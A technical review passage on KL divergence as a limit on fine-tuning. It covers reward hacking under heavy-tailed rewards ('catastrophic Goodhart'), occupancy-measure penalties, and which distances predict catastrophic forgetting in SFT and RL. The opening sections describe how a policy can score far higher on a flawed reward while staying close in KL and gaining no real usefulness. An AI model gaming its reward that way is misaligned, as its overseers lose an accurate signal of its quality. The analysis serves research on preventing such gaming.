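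The construction raises the total probability of all answers with reward above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The table uses c = 10 and compares two pretrained models, one in which the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ and one in which it is 1/t³. The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the log of the average of π(y)/π₀(y) under the fine-tuned model.

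| Reward t | Probability of exceeding t after training | KL, exponential tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

With the heavy tail, the gain in average reward stays at 10 or more while KL approaches zero. If the true value of the answers is light-tailed, its average hardly changes at such a low KL, so the model gets a much higher reward without becoming more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Likewise, if the rarest answers can do enough damage, a tiny KL doesn't limit the expected harm. The √(KL/2) bound avoids this problem only because no answer can score above 1.

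The evidence from real reward models is more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-weight Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Giving the best one 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny part of the space. Light-tailed rewards also don't guarantee success, because their positive result assumes that a reward model's errors are independent of an answer's true value, which they think is false in practice. The theorem also doesn't establish that training will find the low-KL policies. They think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing.

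Later work has tried two remedies, the first of which is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses as the reward the estimated probability that a person would prefer an answer to a reference answer. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the √(KL/2) bound applies to the reward. Kwa and colleagues caution that bounding the reward can distort the goal when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent's profits.

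The other remedy is to replace KL with Rényi divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits average reward for a broad class of heavy tails. The 1/t³ tail is outside that class, but order 2 still gives a limit for any reward with finite variance. In experiments on a 1.5-billion-weight model, Rényi penalties kept the training reward better aligned with a stronger reward model's scores than KL penalties did. The researchers had to raise rewards to powers as high as the tenth to create heavy tails, so the experiments were a stress test and do not show that ordinary rewards behave this way.

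In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a separate objection about the reference model. A pretrained model only predicts what a trusted person would do, so KL measures distance from that prediction rather than from the person's actual behavior. They prove that when the reference is a Bayesian predictor of this kind, a KL limit doesn't reliably control a sufficiently advanced RL agent. They say current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but a fine-tuning experiment suggested that the result may matter in practice.

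### Small changes that accumulate

When a model acts repeatedly, small changes in its actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a policy that sets insulin doses for a simulated patient. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less. Each dose is close to the original policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

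Suppose doses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and training lowers the mean by 0.2. The KL is 0.02 nats per dose. After 100 independent doses, the patient has received 20 units less on average, while the standard deviation of the total is only 10. The chain rule gives a KL of 2 nats for the whole sequence, but a penalty on the average KL per action uses only 0.02.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In the glucose simulator, the original policy had a true reward of −72,600, and training on the flawed reward without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. The best action-level KL penalty gave −73,400, slightly worse than the original policy, while a KL penalty on occupancy gave −48,900. In a traffic simulator, the two kinds of penalty did about equally well.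 The penalty results all use the strength that worked best for each method, which a developer could not pick without knowing the true reward.

The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer per conversation, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Kwa and colleagues reply that KL has the same weakness with heavy tails even when it compares occupancy measures. The current version of *Correlated Proxies* therefore favors chi-squared divergence, a transformation of the order-2 Rényi divergence. In its chatbot experiment, the chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the original model. The difference in reward between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs.

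### High KL without lost ability

KL can also be high when little important has changed. If fine-tuning raises the probability that an answer begins with "Certainly!" from 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent, and the rest of the answer stays the same, KL is 6.9 nats in both directions on every prompt. That is about 2,500 times the average reverse KL for the harmful response in the one-in-a-thousand example.

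The KL divergence caused by a change also depends on how concentrated the original model's output distribution was. For normally distributed actions with a fixed variance, KL equals the squared shift in the mean divided by twice the variance. A shift of 0.1 gives a KL of 0.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 5 nats at a variance of 0.001. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports that shrinking the variance of a reference policy without changing its average actions made the KL penalty and its gradients explode and destabilized training.

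The reward model can affect whether a high KL is a warning sign. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), removing the KL penalty made the policy much worse when it was trained with an ordinary reward model, but better when the reward model was designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers.

A related measure, the loss on reference answers, can rise during a training run even as accuracy improves. Khan and colleagues used SFT to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, its loss on held-out reference solutions rose from 0.44 to 0.98, meaning it assigned less probability to their exact wording. Over the same steps, its accuracy rose from 56.5 to 62.4 percent on mathematics but fell from 52.3 to 45.2 percent on science questions.

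## Which measure predicts forgetting

A distance is useful for limiting forgetting only if it rises and falls with forgetting across fine-tuning methods and settings. Shenfeld and colleagues compared candidate measures on about 2,500 versions of a small network. Forward KL, averaged over inputs from the new task, predicted forgetting best, and weight distances did much worse. In later experiments on language models, the link between forward KL and forgetting was weaker and less consistent.

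### The ParityMNIST experiment

Training a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues designed a small task in which, as in open-ended writing, many different output distributions are equally correct. In ParityMNIST, a network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output a digit of the same parity. For a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

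The network has three layers and ten outputs. Its input is the image's 784 pixels plus a marker for the task, which is 1 for ParityMNIST and −1 for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten categories. The researchers pretrained the network on 500 images from each task, labeling each ParityMNIST image with a digit chosen at random from the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured forgetting on FashionMNIST.

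They compared five training methods. Two used SFT with arbitrary but correct labels. One labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and the other randomly labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Two more used GRPO, an RL method that compares answers to the same prompt, one with a KL penalty and one without. Their reward depended only on parity.

The last method was SFT on "oracle" labels. These come from the distribution closest to the pretrained model in KL among all those that are always correct. To find it, one takes the pretrained model's probabilities for an image, deletes the digits of the wrong parity and rescales the rest to add up to 1. (Forward KL is technically infinite when the new distribution rules out a digit that the old one allowed. The rescaled distribution minimizes the finite part, and it also minimizes reverse KL.)

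The labels can greatly change KL without affecting accuracy. Suppose the pretrained network gives each even digit a probability of 18 percent and each odd digit 2 percent when shown a 6. Fine-tuning then puts 99 percent of the probability on the training labels and spreads the rest evenly over the other digits.

| Training labels for even digits | Probability of a correct answer (%) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
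|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 99.4 | 3.65 | 1.65 |
| 0 or 4 | 99.4 | 2.60 | 0.97 |
| Oracle (all five even digits) | 99.0 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

In the experiment, RL caused less forgetting than SFT with arbitrary labels at the same parity accuracy, and oracle SFT caused even less. A network trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network on both tasks. So forgetting depended more on what the network learned to output than on whether it was trained with SFT or RL.

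### Scores for nine measures

For each method, the researchers tried 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two epochs, for a total of 60 runs, or about 500 models counting intermediate checkpoints. They then fitted a quadratic curve relating forgetting to each measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, and √(1 − R²) is the typical prediction error relative to the overall spread in forgetting.

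| Measure | R² | Typical error, as a share of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Fisher-weighted Euclidean weight change | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Spectral norm of weight change | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Euclidean activation change | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| L1 activation change | 0.52 | 0.69 |
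| L1 weight change | 0.34 | 0.81 |

Sparsity and rank have no score. Every method produced full-rank updates, and none produced sparse ones in float32.

Forward KL may do better than total variation because it keeps growing after the network's answers stop changing. If the "always 0" network in the example keeps training until only 0.01 percent of the probability remains on other digits, forward KL roughly doubles, from 3.65 to 7.42, while total variation rises only from 0.81 to 0.82. If the extra training also damages the old task, only forward KL will have changed much.

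The evidence about weight distance is weaker than the table suggests, because the table omits the Euclidean norm, which L²-SP penalizes and stopping gradient descent early approximately limits. The L1 norm is a poor substitute because it gives much more weight to many tiny changes than the Euclidean norm does.

The Fisher-weighted distance scored 0.58 and KL scored 0.96, but the two differ in their inputs as well as in what they measure. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the Fisher matrix over inputs from the old task and KL over inputs from the new one. For small changes, the Fisher-weighted distance on old inputs approximates KL on the old task, which should follow forgetting closely. The low score probably means that the approximation broke down, as it did in the two-weight model when the displacement was large.

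The table has no row for KL on old inputs, so it doesn't show whether KL on new inputs predicts forgetting better than KL on old inputs or is only the best of the measures tested. The researchers left that row out because a language model has too many earlier tasks to sample. That is a good reason to look for a measure that needs only new prompts, but a small network with one old task was a good place to compare the two.

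The link between KL and forgetting may also be stronger because both tasks use the same ten outputs. A network that learns to answer only 0 or 1 learns to suppress the other eight, which FashionMNIST needs for eight of its ten categories. The task marker allows the network to suppress them only on digits, but nothing in fine-tuning rewards it for limiting the suppression this way. High KL on the new task could therefore damage the old one more directly than it would in a language model.

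### Does KL only measure how much training took place?

As fine-tuning continues, a network usually learns more of the new task, moves farther from its original outputs and weights, and forgets more. Pooling checkpoints from such runs can therefore make almost any distance seem to predict forgetting. But a developer needs to know whether, when two models do equally well on the new task, the one with the higher KL forgets more.

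In ParityMNIST, KL seems to predict forgetting. The two arbitrary labelings gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their results fell on the same curve when plotted against KL. The oracle labels are stronger evidence because the researchers chose them to lower KL without lowering accuracy, and forgetting fell as predicted. L1 weight change also tends to grow during training, yet its R² was only 0.34, so the amount of training can't fully explain the link between KL and forgetting.

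However, Shenfeld and colleagues do not report R² among models with equal accuracy. The labelings differ so much in KL that comparing them provides little evidence about smaller differences, such as those between two SFT runs on the same data.

### Language models and a robot

The experiments on language models used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct and three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. RL used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

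They trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. RL improved performance on the new task while scores on the old ones stayed nearly constant. SFT reached similar performance on the new task but lost old abilities. In mathematics, even small gains came with large drops in the old scores, while in chemistry and tool use the drops became steep only near the highest new-task scores. SFT on chemistry gave the same kind of trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

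For the language models, R² between forward KL and forgetting was 0.71, so the typical error in predicted forgetting is 54 percent of the standard deviation of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors average zero. But this is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, so it does not show that the variation is noise.

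RL and SFT also changed the model's representations by different amounts. The researchers measured how similar the activations for random Wikipedia paragraphs were to one another, before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means these similarities did not change, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56 at similar accuracy on the new task. So a measure of relative positions can distinguish the methods, even though raw activation distances predicted forgetting poorly in the small network.

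### When the correlation turns negative

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the KL result in a more realistic setting. They trained language models on new knowledge from either 5,000 synthetic news stories that contradict what the models had learned or 3,226 biomedical texts. For each model and set of documents, they compared several training methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and fine-tuning with a KL penalty. They correlated the average KL per token on the training documents with declines in instruction following and mathematics. In the table, a positive number means methods with higher KL tended to cause more forgetting.

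| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation uses only six models, a limitation that Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5 percent level, and none of these does. Still, the 95 percent interval around −0.55 runs from roughly −0.94 to 0.47, which is hard to reconcile with a link as strong as the one in ParityMNIST.

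The differences between the studies' designs may matter as much as the differences between their models. In their main comparison, Padmanabhan and colleagues used one learning rate for all the fine-tuning variants of a given model on a given dataset. The learning rates in ParityMNIST ranged from 0.000003 to 0.001, so some runs changed the network far more than others. KL may be good at distinguishing small changes to the network from large ones but poor at ranking methods that change it by similar amounts.

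A single KL value also can't account for how unevenly a model forgets. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 25 points in mathematics and 15 in instruction following, but its score on a test of multistep reasoning rose by 1. The model generally lost the most in abilities it had gained after pretraining. Across tasks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 for this model, and between 0.56 and 0.98 for the other three.

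Penalizing KL during training gave similarly mixed results. Training on the news stories lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's mathematics score from 37.2 percent to 23.9 without the penalty, but only to 36.2 with it. The 7B model's score fell from 49.9 percent to 24.5 without the penalty, and still fell to 27.6 with it.

### The same KL, different losses

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues found a clearer decline with KL, though its steepness depended on the model. They used GRPO to train Mistral and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 to be safe, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics at several learning rates, with and without LoRA. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL from the starting model grew. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token in every model, but larger models kept higher scores at a given KL.

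Their own method, FRPO, changes the safety training that comes before fine-tuning. It maximizes the lowest average reward that any model within a certain KL could have, rather than the average reward. In practice, it gives extra weight to the worst answers. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral in 48 ways. The versions prepared with FRPO stayed safer than those prepared with GRPO across the range of KL.

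Their derivation helps to explain how the same KL can do different amounts of damage. For a small KL per answer, ρ, the largest possible fall in the average score is about

√(2ρ) · s

where s is the standard deviation of the scores that the model's answers receive before fine-tuning. If all the answers score about the same, making some more probable and others less so can't change the average much. With ρ = 0.02, the limit is 0.014 when s is 0.07, as at the end of the safety training, and 0.10 when s is 0.5, as in their mathematics training.

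In the mathematics experiment, forgetting again depended on earlier training, this time with equal performance on the new task. Two models, one trained with GRPO and the other with FRPO, both scored 73.0 percent on a mathematics test before fine-tuning on code. Afterward, the GRPO model scored 42.3 percent and the FRPO model 64.5 percent, although their coding scores were almost identical (62.5 and 62.4). Sabbaghi and colleagues don't report KL for these runs, so the model that forgot less may also have moved less by that measure.

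### KL on old prompts

The √(KL/2) bound applies to forgetting when KL is measured on prompts from the old task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the bound for a sequence of tasks and concludes that researchers have been measuring and penalizing KL on the wrong prompts. KL on the new task is a reliable substitute only if the old and new prompts are similar enough. In the earlier financial-advice example, KL on financial prompts would be the same for the broad and narrow solutions.

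To test RL, they trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn: questions from medical books, navigation, geometry and other mathematics, puzzles, and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because these were less likely to be in the pretraining data. The table gives the average accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights, measured on each task right after training on it and on all five tasks at the end.

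| Method | Right after each task (%) | At the end (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty on the new task | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

RL clearly forgot in this sequence, but less than SFT did. The ordinary KL penalty raised this model's final accuracy by almost 4 points. Luo and colleagues dismiss the penalty because it slowed learning and did not consistently improve final accuracy across the three model sizes they tried.

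CPO needs no data from old tasks. After each task, it records which weights moved the most, and during later tasks it penalizes the sum of the absolute changes in those weights. KL on the old tasks' prompts stayed much lower with CPO than with GSPO, as the paper's theory predicts, but a comparison of two methods can't establish how well that KL predicts forgetting in general.

The experiments with CPO also show that limiting weight changes can work if the limit applies to the right weights. Penalizing the absolute changes in the weights CPO selects gave a final accuracy of 67.3 percent. Penalizing changes in an equal number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2 percent, barely above the 55.9 percent of GSPO alone. Penalizing the squares of the changes in the weights CPO selects gave 57.4 percent.

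### Why SFT usually forgets more than RL

Researchers disagree about what protects old abilities in RL. One explanation is on-policy sampling, which means training on answers that the current model has just generated. If so, models trained this way should forget little, and models trained on a fixed dataset should forget more. Another is that training pushes the model toward some distribution of outputs, and the model forgets little when that distribution is close to the original model's. In that case, a fixed dataset with the right contents could work just as well. The third is that researchers have run SFT with settings that cause needless damage, so careful tuning would close most of the gap with RL.

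Shenfeld and colleagues favor on-policy sampling as the cause of RL's low KL. They compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effect of sampling from that of another feature of RL, its use of wrong answers as negative examples. GRPO has both features. 1–0 Reinforce, a simpler RL method, trains only on the model's own correct answers. Ordinary SFT has neither feature, and SimPO learns from correct and incorrect answers that other models wrote. 1–0 Reinforce gave results like GRPO's, while SimPO behaved like SFT, so learning from wrong answers did not explain why RL protected old abilities.

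They also offer a mathematical reason. If a model samples answers and discards the wrong ones, the remaining answers follow its original distribution restricted to correct answers. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the lowest reverse KL from the model. That distance is −log p, where p is the model's initial probability of being right, so a model that is right 20 percent of the time has to move at least 1.61 nats to always be right. Under certain conditions, repeating this process converges to the correct policy closest to the starting model. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, so for them the theorem describes only a tendency.

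This argument supports the target explanation as much as the sampling one, because what keeps KL low is the distribution of the retained answers. Someone could collect such answers in advance and train on them with SFT. Several experiments vary the source of the training text and the target separately:

| Training method | Trains on the current model's own samples? | Target close to the original model? | Forgetting |
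|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with arbitrary labels | No | No | High |
| SFT with oracle labels | No | Yes | Lower than RL |
| SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs | No | Yes | Same as RL |
| DiSC | No | Fairly | About half of SFT's in one comparison |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low in most studies |
| SDPO | Yes | Not reliably | Higher than GRPO, with some collapses |

Padmanabhan and colleagues propose DiSC, which splits a document into a beginning and a later sentence. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the sentence from the beginning. The model in training is given only the sentence and learns to match the frozen copy's token probabilities, without generating any text. At the highest learning rate in one comparison, DiSC learned more from the documents than ordinary fine-tuning and lost fewer points in instruction following (8.4 versus 14.9).

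In the same study, the researchers had the original model rephrase each document, then fine-tuned it on the result. Forgetting was about as bad as with the original documents and sometimes far worse. In Qwen3-8B, the score for instruction following fell from 85.5 to 49.9 percent, compared with a fall to 75.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The model had each document in its context when it wrote the new version, so the text could still be improbable without that context. The texts were also a fixed set, so this was not a test of fully on-policy training.

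Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, provide such a test with SDPO, in which the model generates an answer and a teacher version of the same model, which also sees feedback or a solution, supplies target probabilities for every token. They trained a model with SDPO on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Right after learning each of the first two tasks, it did better on them than the model trained with GRPO. But by the end, its tool use score was 9.9 percent, down from 48.9 before any training, and it had fallen below its starting level in logic and general knowledge. The GRPO model finished above its starting level in every category.

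That version of SDPO used a frozen teacher. When the teacher moved 5 percent of the way toward the student at each step, the model collapsed during the third task. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors and odd formatting passed from student to teacher and back. On-policy sampling is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The frozen-teacher result also makes the target explanation harder to apply, because the feedback can move a teacher's answers away from the original distribution even when its weights stay fixed.

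The target is also central to a theoretical result by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. They describe a model that produces an old behavior with probability β and a new one otherwise. In the simplest case, the two behaviors never give the same output. SFT on new data alone then minimizes

log( 1 / (1 − β) )

plus a term that doesn't depend on β. This is 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0, so training removes the old behavior even if the model already performs both perfectly. They represent RL as minimizing KL from the model to a target that includes the old behavior with probability α, and this training ends at β = α.

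RL has an advantage here because its target includes the old behavior, while the SFT data do not. By the paper's formulas, SFT would also end at β = α if a share α of its data were old examples. If the RL target contained only the new behavior, the KL would be infinite for any β above zero, so the old behavior would disappear under RL too. The setup also has no prompts, so making one behavior more likely necessarily makes the other less likely. A language model can learn to answer chemistry questions without becoming less likely to write a poem when asked for one. Whether it does depends on the weights the two abilities share.

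### SFT with better settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) make the case for hyperparameters in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated experiments in which SFT had caused severe forgetting, changing only the learning rate and batch size. One set of experiments came from *Retaining by Doing*, by Howard Chen and others, which had attributed RL's low forgetting to on-policy data. Each cell below gives the change in score on the new task, followed by the average change on five old ones.

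| Llama model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower learning rate and smaller batches | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| 8B, instruction following | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| 1B, instruction following | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

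Most of SFT's disadvantage disappears with the new settings. In the 8B model, SFT retains about as much as GRPO, though GRPO learns more in the second row. In the 1B model, GRPO still forgets 2.6 to 3.6 points less. The comparison favors SFT because its settings were adjusted, while GRPO ran at only one setting. But GRPO had an explicit KL penalty in every row except the first, so its results in those rows do not come from on-policy sampling alone.

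They also compared SFT with SDFT, an on-policy method in which the model learns from a version of itself that has seen a demonstration. They tuned both methods to maximize the sum of new-task gain and old-task retention. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost an average of 1.4 over nine old abilities, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. Results on tool use were nearly equal. SDFT was clearly better on bar-exam questions, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, compared with 23.3 and 9.9 for SFT. With the average loss limited to 3 points, SDFT could gain at most 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT 7.3.

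Tuning therefore explains much of the reported difference, but an on-policy method still has an advantage when the new task is hard to learn without forgetting. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but it too could forget badly when tuned only for performance on the new task.

These results conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues on chemistry. Both groups fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on the same question set, and the earlier sweep included settings close to those that worked well in the later one, so poor tuning does not fully explain the SFT losses that the earlier study reported. The choice of old tasks may partly explain the disagreement. In the tuned chemistry run with an average loss of only 1.4 points, instruction following fell by 9 points while coding rose by almost 6. High learning rates also lowered scores by 20 to 49 points on tests that require written answers,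 but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that would not require testing old abilities. They tracked the loss on the new task and the L1, Euclidean and maximum norms of the weight change, both absolute and relative. None of these noticeably distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others. They give no figures, but they directly tested the Euclidean norm, which is missing from the ParityMNIST table.

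Arithmetic on the first row of the Llama table suggests how weight distance could fail to predict forgetting. The run that lost 33 points had five times the learning rate of the retuned run, which forgot nothing, but its batches were eight times as large, so it took an eighth as many steps. Its weights would have moved about 0.6 times as far as the retuned run's if every step had pointed the same way, and about 1.8 times as far if the steps had pointed in random directions. Joshi and colleagues did not track KL, so their runs don't show whether it would have predicted the forgetting when weight distance did not.

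## What it means to stop at a step, weight or KL limit

In Joshi and colleagues' first Llama comparison, the run that lost 33 points on old tasks took an eighth as many steps as the run that lost none. A step limit would therefore have cut the harmless run short without stopping the harmful one. A developer can instead stop when the training loss, weight distance or KL divergence reaches a chosen value, but each of these rules, like a step limit, controls only one quantity and lets the others vary.

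| Rule | Measurement | Fixed at the stop | Can still differ between runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | A counter, at every step | Number of updates | Loss, weight distance and behavior | None |
| Training loss | Average over recent batches, at every step | Fit to the training answers | Weight distance, and behavior on other inputs | Almost none |
| Weight distance | Norm of Δ, at every step or every few dozen | Length of the displacement in one norm | Its direction, and so loss and behavior | A stored copy of θ₀ and one pass over the weights |
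| KL divergence | Log ratios on sampled answers, usually every few dozen steps | Average change in output probabilities on the chosen prompts | Behavior on other prompts, and hidden states | Running one or both models, sometimes generating answers |

Forward KL takes less compute to monitor than reverse KL. The developer can sample answers from the pretrained model once and store them with their log-probabilities, so each check only requires running the current model on those answers. For reverse KL, each check requires new answers from the current model and their log-probabilities under both models, although RL already generates such answers during training.

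Frequent checks of a noisy measurement tend to stop a run too soon. Suppose the true KL is 0.04 nats, the limit is 0.05 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01. A single estimate has a 16 percent chance of exceeding the limit, but with 20 independent estimates the chance that at least one exceeds it is 97 percent. The loss on a small batch can likewise fall below its target by chance. Infrequent checks can stop a run too late, because the model may pass the limit long before the next check.

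### The same loss at different learning rates

Runs stopped at the same training loss, rather than the same step count, have learned the training data equally well, but the models may still have changed by different amounts. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on conversations meant to teach helpful and harmless behavior. They used a range of learning rates, each held constant after warmup, and compared checkpoints with the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their hidden states had rotated further from the original ones, as measured by the average principal angle.

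In OLMo 1, most of this difference arose early. The angle rose rapidly in the first steps, and the ranking of learning rates by angle soon stabilized, while the training loss stayed similar across rates. To find out why, the researchers measured loss and angle partway along each of the first 100 updates. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the fraction of the update applied, but each additional portion of the update reduced the loss by less.

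For example, suppose a full update lowers the loss by 1 unit and rotates the hidden states by 1 unit, while half an update lowers the loss by 0.75 units and rotates them by 0.5. If every update works like the first and the rotations add up, three full updates lower the loss by 3 units with 3 units of rotation, while four half-sized updates lower it by the same amount with only 2.

The weights may also have moved farther at the higher rates. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on English to a loss of 3.2 nats, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, up to a point. Below that, halving the rate doubled the number of steps, so their product ηt stayed constant, and forgetting didn't decrease further. As in the artificial-grammar experiment, a lower learning rate at the same ηt reduces the movement that noise causes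 under Adam but not the steady movement, which would explain why forgetting decreased and then leveled off.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

Prashant and colleagues turned their bound on forgetting into a training schedule. The bound's main term for one step is C₁·η·√L, so with a constant learning rate it is largest at the start, when the loss is high. Their method, FINCH, instead sets

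η = κ / √L

where κ is a constant. The rate is κ/2 at a loss of 4 and 2κ at a loss of 0.25. Every step then adds the same amount to the bound, and after T steps the total is at most T·(C₁κ + C₂κ²). Under this schedule a limit on steps is also a limit on the bound, although nobody knows the values of C₁ and C₂. In practice FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate at 0.00005.

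One experiment taught two models facts about 200 invented authors. The table gives accuracy on the new facts, followed by the average change on four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5, 0 | 52.8, 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5, −9.6 | 83.3, −9.0 |
| SFT at a low learning rate | 65.8, −1.5 | 69.5, −1.4 |
| Euclidean penalty | 83.5, −5.4 | 82.8, −6.4 |
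| LoRA | 82.3, −7.4 | 82.0, −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3, +0.1 | 84.3, −1.2 |

FINCH removed most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy, while the Euclidean penalty removed less than half. The low-rate runs learned much less, though Marek and colleagues' results suggest they may just have needed more steps.

The bound does not explain FINCH's success well, because its proof assumes plain gradient descent, where a high loss allows large gradients and therefore large steps. The experiments used AdamW, which removes most of this effect by rescaling the gradient. Under AdamW, FINCH mainly shortens the early steps, like a long warmup. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that hidden states rotate most at the start.

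### Stopping, penalizing and projecting

A developer can enforce a distance limit by stopping training when the model reaches it, penalizing distance throughout training, or projecting the model back whenever it crosses the limit. These three procedures can produce different models at the same distance.

Take the earlier example of a two-weight loss with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and a minimum at (1, 1). The table gives the displacement when Euclidean distance is limited to 0.71.

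| Procedure | Gradient descent, small steps | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on reaching the limit | (0.707, 0.012) | (0.500, 0.500) |
| Penalty with α = 4.14, until convergence | (0.707, 0.024) | (0.707, 0.024) |
| Projection after every step | (0.707, 0.024) | (0.500, 0.500) |

Under gradient descent the choice hardly matters. Under Adam, stopping leaves the model at the best point in the box implied by Adam's step limit, not the best point in the ball the developer chose. Projecting the model back onto the ball doesn't help, however long the run lasts, because Adam moves both weights by equal amounts. This takes the model straight outward from (0.5, 0.5), and projection brings it straight back.

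The penalty has its own drawback, because the developer has to find the value 4.14, and another task would need a different one.

Stopping also affects which data the model trains on. If a run reaches its limit halfway through the first epoch, the model never trains on the other half. With a penalty or projection, the model can train on all the data, but training can keep changing it within the limit. Whether those changes do harm depends on the kind of limit. In the grammar experiment, a pull toward the pretrained weights preserved old representations through millions of further steps.

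A KL limit is harder to enforce by projection than a weight limit, because no simple formula gives the nearest weights with a permitted KL. The developer could shrink the displacement instead, but the effect on KL is predictable only for small changes, so they would have to measure KL again afterward.

### Which model a KL limit refers to

In RL, "stopping at a target KL" often means ending one round of updates, after which the run continues. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm, collects a batch of answers and then makes several passes over it. Many implementations estimate the KL between the current model and the one that generated the batch, and skip the remaining passes if it exceeds a target. The current model then generates a new batch and becomes the new reference, so it can still move far from the pretrained model over the whole run.

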